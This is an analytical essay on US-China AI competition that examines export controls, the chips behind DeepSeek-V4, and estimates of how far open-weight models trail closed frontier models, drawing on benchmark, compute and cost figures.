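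Other critics question how much a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Michael Horowitz argues that deploying AI fastest matters more than having the best model, and that cheap, open, second-best models spread easily. Both objections imply that a lead could last and still be worth less than Amodei supposes, so neither supports the strong claim.

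The US did not follow his advice for long. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed to license them again in July. In December it said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Chinese government was also reducing demand. According to Brussels Report, it asked publicly owned computing centres to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described his company as "100% out of China". Analytics India Magazine reported that at Davos in January 2026 Amodei likened selling the chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His forecast depended on well-enforced controls, which never fully existed, so what has happened since is not a clean test of it.

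### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, is the best available evidence on whether chips hold DeepSeek back. Its larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek named the training chips in its V3 report but not in its V4 report.

In February, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation and are barred from China under US rules. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) added that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) also concluded that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips, but described the company as limited to old Hoppers. Tom's Hardware reported instead that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

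DeepSeek probably did not pretrain V4 on Huawei chips. Huawei confirmed only that its machines could run V4. In June, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that V4 had been trained further on 1,000 Ascend chips, but that work came after pretraining. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) described the plan as a step beyond Ascend's main role so far, running DeepSeek's models. Training V5 on Ascend chips would hardly be a new step if DeepSeek had already pretrained V4 on them. It is not known which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used, or how many.

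The shortage is much better documented. DeepSeek said that "constraints on high-end compute" limited how many requests V4-Pro could serve, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new Ascend 950 machines shipped in volume. The Chinese news site 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translated, attributed V4's delay partly to moving the training software from Nvidia to Huawei, and reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. In October 2026, Shan and Patel still wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

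Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. ChinaTalk equates this to about one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality, though the number sounds close to the millions in Amodei's argument. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 would be 4% of Nvidia's, or about two weeks of Nvidia's production. The two figures are roughly consistent because American production also includes chips from Google and Amazon.

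Huawei may yet prove Amodei wrong about Chinese chips. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that they might take 10 to 15 years to catch up. Liang has told investors that training on domestic chips is a priority and that Huawei could start delivering them in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports a target of 2027 for the first full training run. Until DeepSeek completes that run, Huawei will have shown only that its chips can run and refine a large model, which is easier than pretraining one.

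V4 therefore supports Amodei's view that chips are the binding constraint, but it is less reassuring about enforcement. If the official was right about the Blackwells, DeepSeek still needed American chips and was able to get them. That would be consistent with Amodei's claim that smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips but not millions, though it would not confirm it.

### What Amodei has said since

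Amodei's forecast is now a little later. In June 2026, he wrote that the AI he had expected in 2026 or 2027 was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". His policy on chips has not changed. When other companies accused Anthropic that summer of lobbying against open-weight models, he denied seeking a ban (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). The denial is consistent with what he told ChinaTalk in 2025, that a model's power matters far more than whether its developer releases the parameters.

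Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure one, and cites a study in which the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. With k = 11, the formula gives 21 months, which is within that range, though national totals are only a loose stand-in for the budgets of individual developers. Yet Chris McGuire, who defends the controls in the Council on Foreign Relations' article, put the actual lead at about seven months in April 2026. At 4x a year, that corresponds to little more than a twofold advantage. Anthropic blames loopholes and distillation for keeping Chinese developers so close, but published research and good engineering must also be part of the reason.

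In September 2026 Amodei changed his emphasis. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* still called a Chinese lead a grave danger, but it also asked for slower progress everywhere. 阿波罗新闻网's *他存心置北京于死地* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the essay, quotes him as saying that development had sped up markedly since the summer because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He had hoped this process might make a lead durable, but he now warned that it could outrun anyone's ability to control it, and proposed talks with China modelled on the Cold War arms limitation talks. In early 2025 he had been sceptical of such cooperation, and told ChinaTalk that a two-year lead might allow the United States to spend six months making its own systems safe. The same pause would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

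## How quickly other developers have caught up since

McGuire's seven-month figure is one of many estimates of how far the followers trail. The others range from about two to ten months, and people often quote them all as if they measured the same thing.

### How to measure a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over several years. The lag is the time between the day the closed model became available and the day the open-weight model's parameters became public.

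Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available for download on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days earlier. Raschka gives these lags for major releases:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
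| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon | 175 days |

By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model itself had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so it is lowest on release day. It also measures only past progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A leader would most like to know how long open-weight developers will need to reach 368, but nobody knows yet.

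Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of three months. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. R1's lag was 130 days, a little over four months. By these two indices, the followers in 2026 were about as far behind as R1 had been, or slightly less.

### Four answers for DeepSeek-V4

Estimates of how far DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails the frontier depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, and puts the model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 months behind. The tests that DeepSeek chose to publish also suggest a lag of about two months. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately three to six months", as reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*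 (Gordon, 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a lag of about eight months and judged V4 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI fits both to the results of many models on many tasks, then rescales θ so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the day before it, scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points means fourteen times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 should succeed about one time in fifteen.

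The individual results show where this gap comes from.

| Test | What it measures | V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | translating programs between languages | 44% | 78% |
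| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer security challenges | 32% | 71% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it barely distinguishes them. The large differences are on the last three tests, which DeepSeek left out of its report. Two of those, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use questions that are not public.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them afterward to target V4's weaknesses. But it weights five fields equally, and two of them, computer security and abstract reasoning, rest on a single test each in this comparison. V4 did badly on both, and CAISI estimated the security score from only part of the test. The eight-month estimate is therefore less certain than it looks. CAISI later placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. However, the results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*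 (2026) no longer include ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, so the drop from eight months to six may be partly due to the change of tests.

ChinaTalk also thought V4 felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted. It translated a Chinese programmer's account of testing V4, which praised the model's broad knowledge and how rarely it invented facts in long projects. But the programmer also found that V4 sometimes dropped requirements when a project grew large, and that its software designs were plainer than those of Claude Opus.

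### Has the gap grown or shrunk since R1?

Open-weight models generally trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. The lag can be measured as the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Based on about 110 such comparisons across 17 benchmarks, the estimated lag in spring 2026 was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

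Developers can tune a model to a public test, either by training it on similar tasks or by failing to remove the questions from the training text. This probably explains most of the difference. A smaller bias can lower scores instead, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where the setup may be faulty.

Other measurements show the gap narrowing. By yaroslavvb's estimate, it fell from 9.8 months at the release of V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months in mid-2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag in computer security tasks shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

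Part of this conflict comes from where the trend line starts. V3 was far behind the leaders on reasoning tests, but R1, released less than four weeks later, was close to them. The gap therefore falls steeply if measured from V3 and stays flat or rises if measured from R1. Yaroslavvb also scores old models on an index built from the hard tests of 2026, on which early models do so poorly that their order is partly noise.

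*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), avoids that problem by using different tests for different periods. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. In reasoning, they took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, because the original R1 fell short in these tests and only DeepSeek's May 2025 update caught up. In agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

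Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the analysts chose where each one begins. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. By the analysts' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days in the era of agents, so by the time a developer has spent five months matching one model, two or three newer ones are out.

凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the smallest gap reported in the news. It cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% in October 2026, down from 15% early in the year. This is a difference in scores. On the benchmark LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Converting that 2.3-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

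A gap in benchmark scores can also reopen quickly. In October, Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the open-weight models' deficit on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). By 4 December, the deficit was back at 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time.

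These figures don't establish a trend. The general indices support a lag of three to four months in 2026, while private tests support one closer to eight. The private tests are the better guide to who could do new and difficult work first.

### Models that the leaders have not released

All these measurements begin when a closed model is released, but its developer has usually had it for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a gap of 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from an assumed end of training in mid-February 2026 to the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but didn't release it until April 2025.

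The gap between when two developers finish training comparable models is the gap between their public releases, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, and Fable 5 had come out 114 days after its training finished. If Amazon had released Ergo on the day it finished training, the gap would be 289 days. Amazon surely needed some time as well, so the true gap is smaller. But a follower has less reason to wait, because the dangers of a model at that level are already familiar. The leaders' private lead is therefore probably longer than their public one, though outsiders can rarely check by how much.

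This matters most when a company's lead helps it get further ahead. The company can use an unreleased model in its own research as soon as the model works, while customers and competitors have to wait for its release.

### Amodei's prediction about reasoning models

In January 2025, Amodei expected that the period when several companies could make good reasoning models would end quickly as spending on them rose. Nearly two years later, at least twelve companies make such models. Six are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Amazon) and six are Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi).

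*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released only in September, on the Intelligence Index, although most of these companies are arguably well behind the best and the standard for "good" keeps moving. The cost of the later stages of training has not shut out small companies either. Z.ai had revenue of just $105 million in 2025 and still matched GPT-5.2 within six months on CAISI's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more of this later training, so Moonshot could afford more of the scaling that Amodei expected to leave followers behind.

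The prediction was wrong as he stated it, but the narrower claim that only a few companies take turns at the very top still holds. He names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only three of the fifteen best models on LiveBench in October were Chinese. His general argument about leads depends only on this narrower claim.

### Why followers are closer than their budgets suggest

The catch-up formula can also convert a lag into a ratio of budgets. If costs fall fourfold a year, a three-month lag implies that the leader spends 4^(3/12) ≈ 1.4 times as much as the follower, and a four-month lag implies 4^(4/12) ≈ 1.6 times as much. Even CAISI's figure of eight months would imply a ratio of only 2.5.

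Moonshot caught up with OpenAI using much less compute than a fourfold yearly fall in the compute needed would predict. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. Moonshot thus needed about an eleventh of the compute for nearly the same score. A fourfold yearly fall would only have halved the compute needed in that time, which leaves a further sixfold difference unexplained. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but that figure would have to be six times too high to account for the remaining difference by itself.

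Faster progress in efficiency can't fully explain the catch-up either, since costs would have to fall more than a hundredfold a year. Followers must be benefiting from something the formula leaves out, and copying is the obvious candidate. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others identify it, reverse-engineer it and close the gap, a process that distillation speeds up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms help supply the training data.

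Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own designs, including a new training algorithm and a new form of attention. The autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether such designs or distillation better explained Chinese progress. American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese developers released only small, fast models, which critics took as an admission that they depended on it. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. 佘 calls it a direct counterexample to the critics' claim, but Moonshot built it on K3, which predates those two months, and could have used data it had already collected. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) still counted the crackdown among the pressures that might put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

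Two more ordinary explanations probably matter as well. A follower knows which approach worked and can skip the failed experiments. Many of the scores also come from public tests, which may understate the lag and so make the missing factor look larger than it is. If the private tests are right and the lag is 8 to 10 months, the implied ratio rises to between 2.5 and 3.2, still far short of eleven.

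### Who can train, host and use such a model

Training a model near the frontier is still limited to a small number of companies. At V3's efficiency and GPU rental price, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost roughly $10 million, but total development again cost far more. DeepSeek, which had long relied on High-Flyer's money, was seeking outside investors in April 2026, and stock market investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion that July. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai. A group with much less money can still retrain an open-weight model for its own purposes, much as DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 for a small fraction of V3's cost.

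Hosting means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of eleven Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. The text being processed also takes up memory, so a host would want two machines with eight chips each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. A university department, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could pay this, at least for a few weeks. A private person with a gaming computer can run only smaller models, but according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less as of August 2025.

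Anyone with a credit card can use such a model through a hosted service. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro at its release and Moonshot charged $4 for Kimi, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their best models. American companies also sell cheaper models, and it is fairer to compare V4 with one of similar ability. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $4.50, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. V4's total cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

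The value users get for their money has changed more than the lag behind the frontier. A model four months behind was mostly a curiosity in 2025, but in 2026 it can do paid work. Cloutier and colleagues write of early 2025 that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That must be an exaggeration, given how many people downloaded the app, but R1 was chiefly good at problems with checkable answers. Cloutier and colleagues consider Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. Fireworks, an American hosting company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March.

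A small group doesn't have to train a model, only wait until somebody publishes one good enough for its purpose, and whoever hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Toner's adaptation buffer, the time left to prepare before a frontier capability reaches anyone who can rent a few machines, is therefore somewhere between three and ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in computer security at six to seven months. It found the same month that an open-weight model could already enable a serious form of cyber misuse at modest cost.

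States gain less from downloadable models because they could usually afford to host such models anyway, and those competing for the lead want models that the leaders have not released. States also want to run many copies at once for research, intelligence or military use. The number they can run depends on their supply of chips, as DeepSeek's trouble serving V4-Pro showed.
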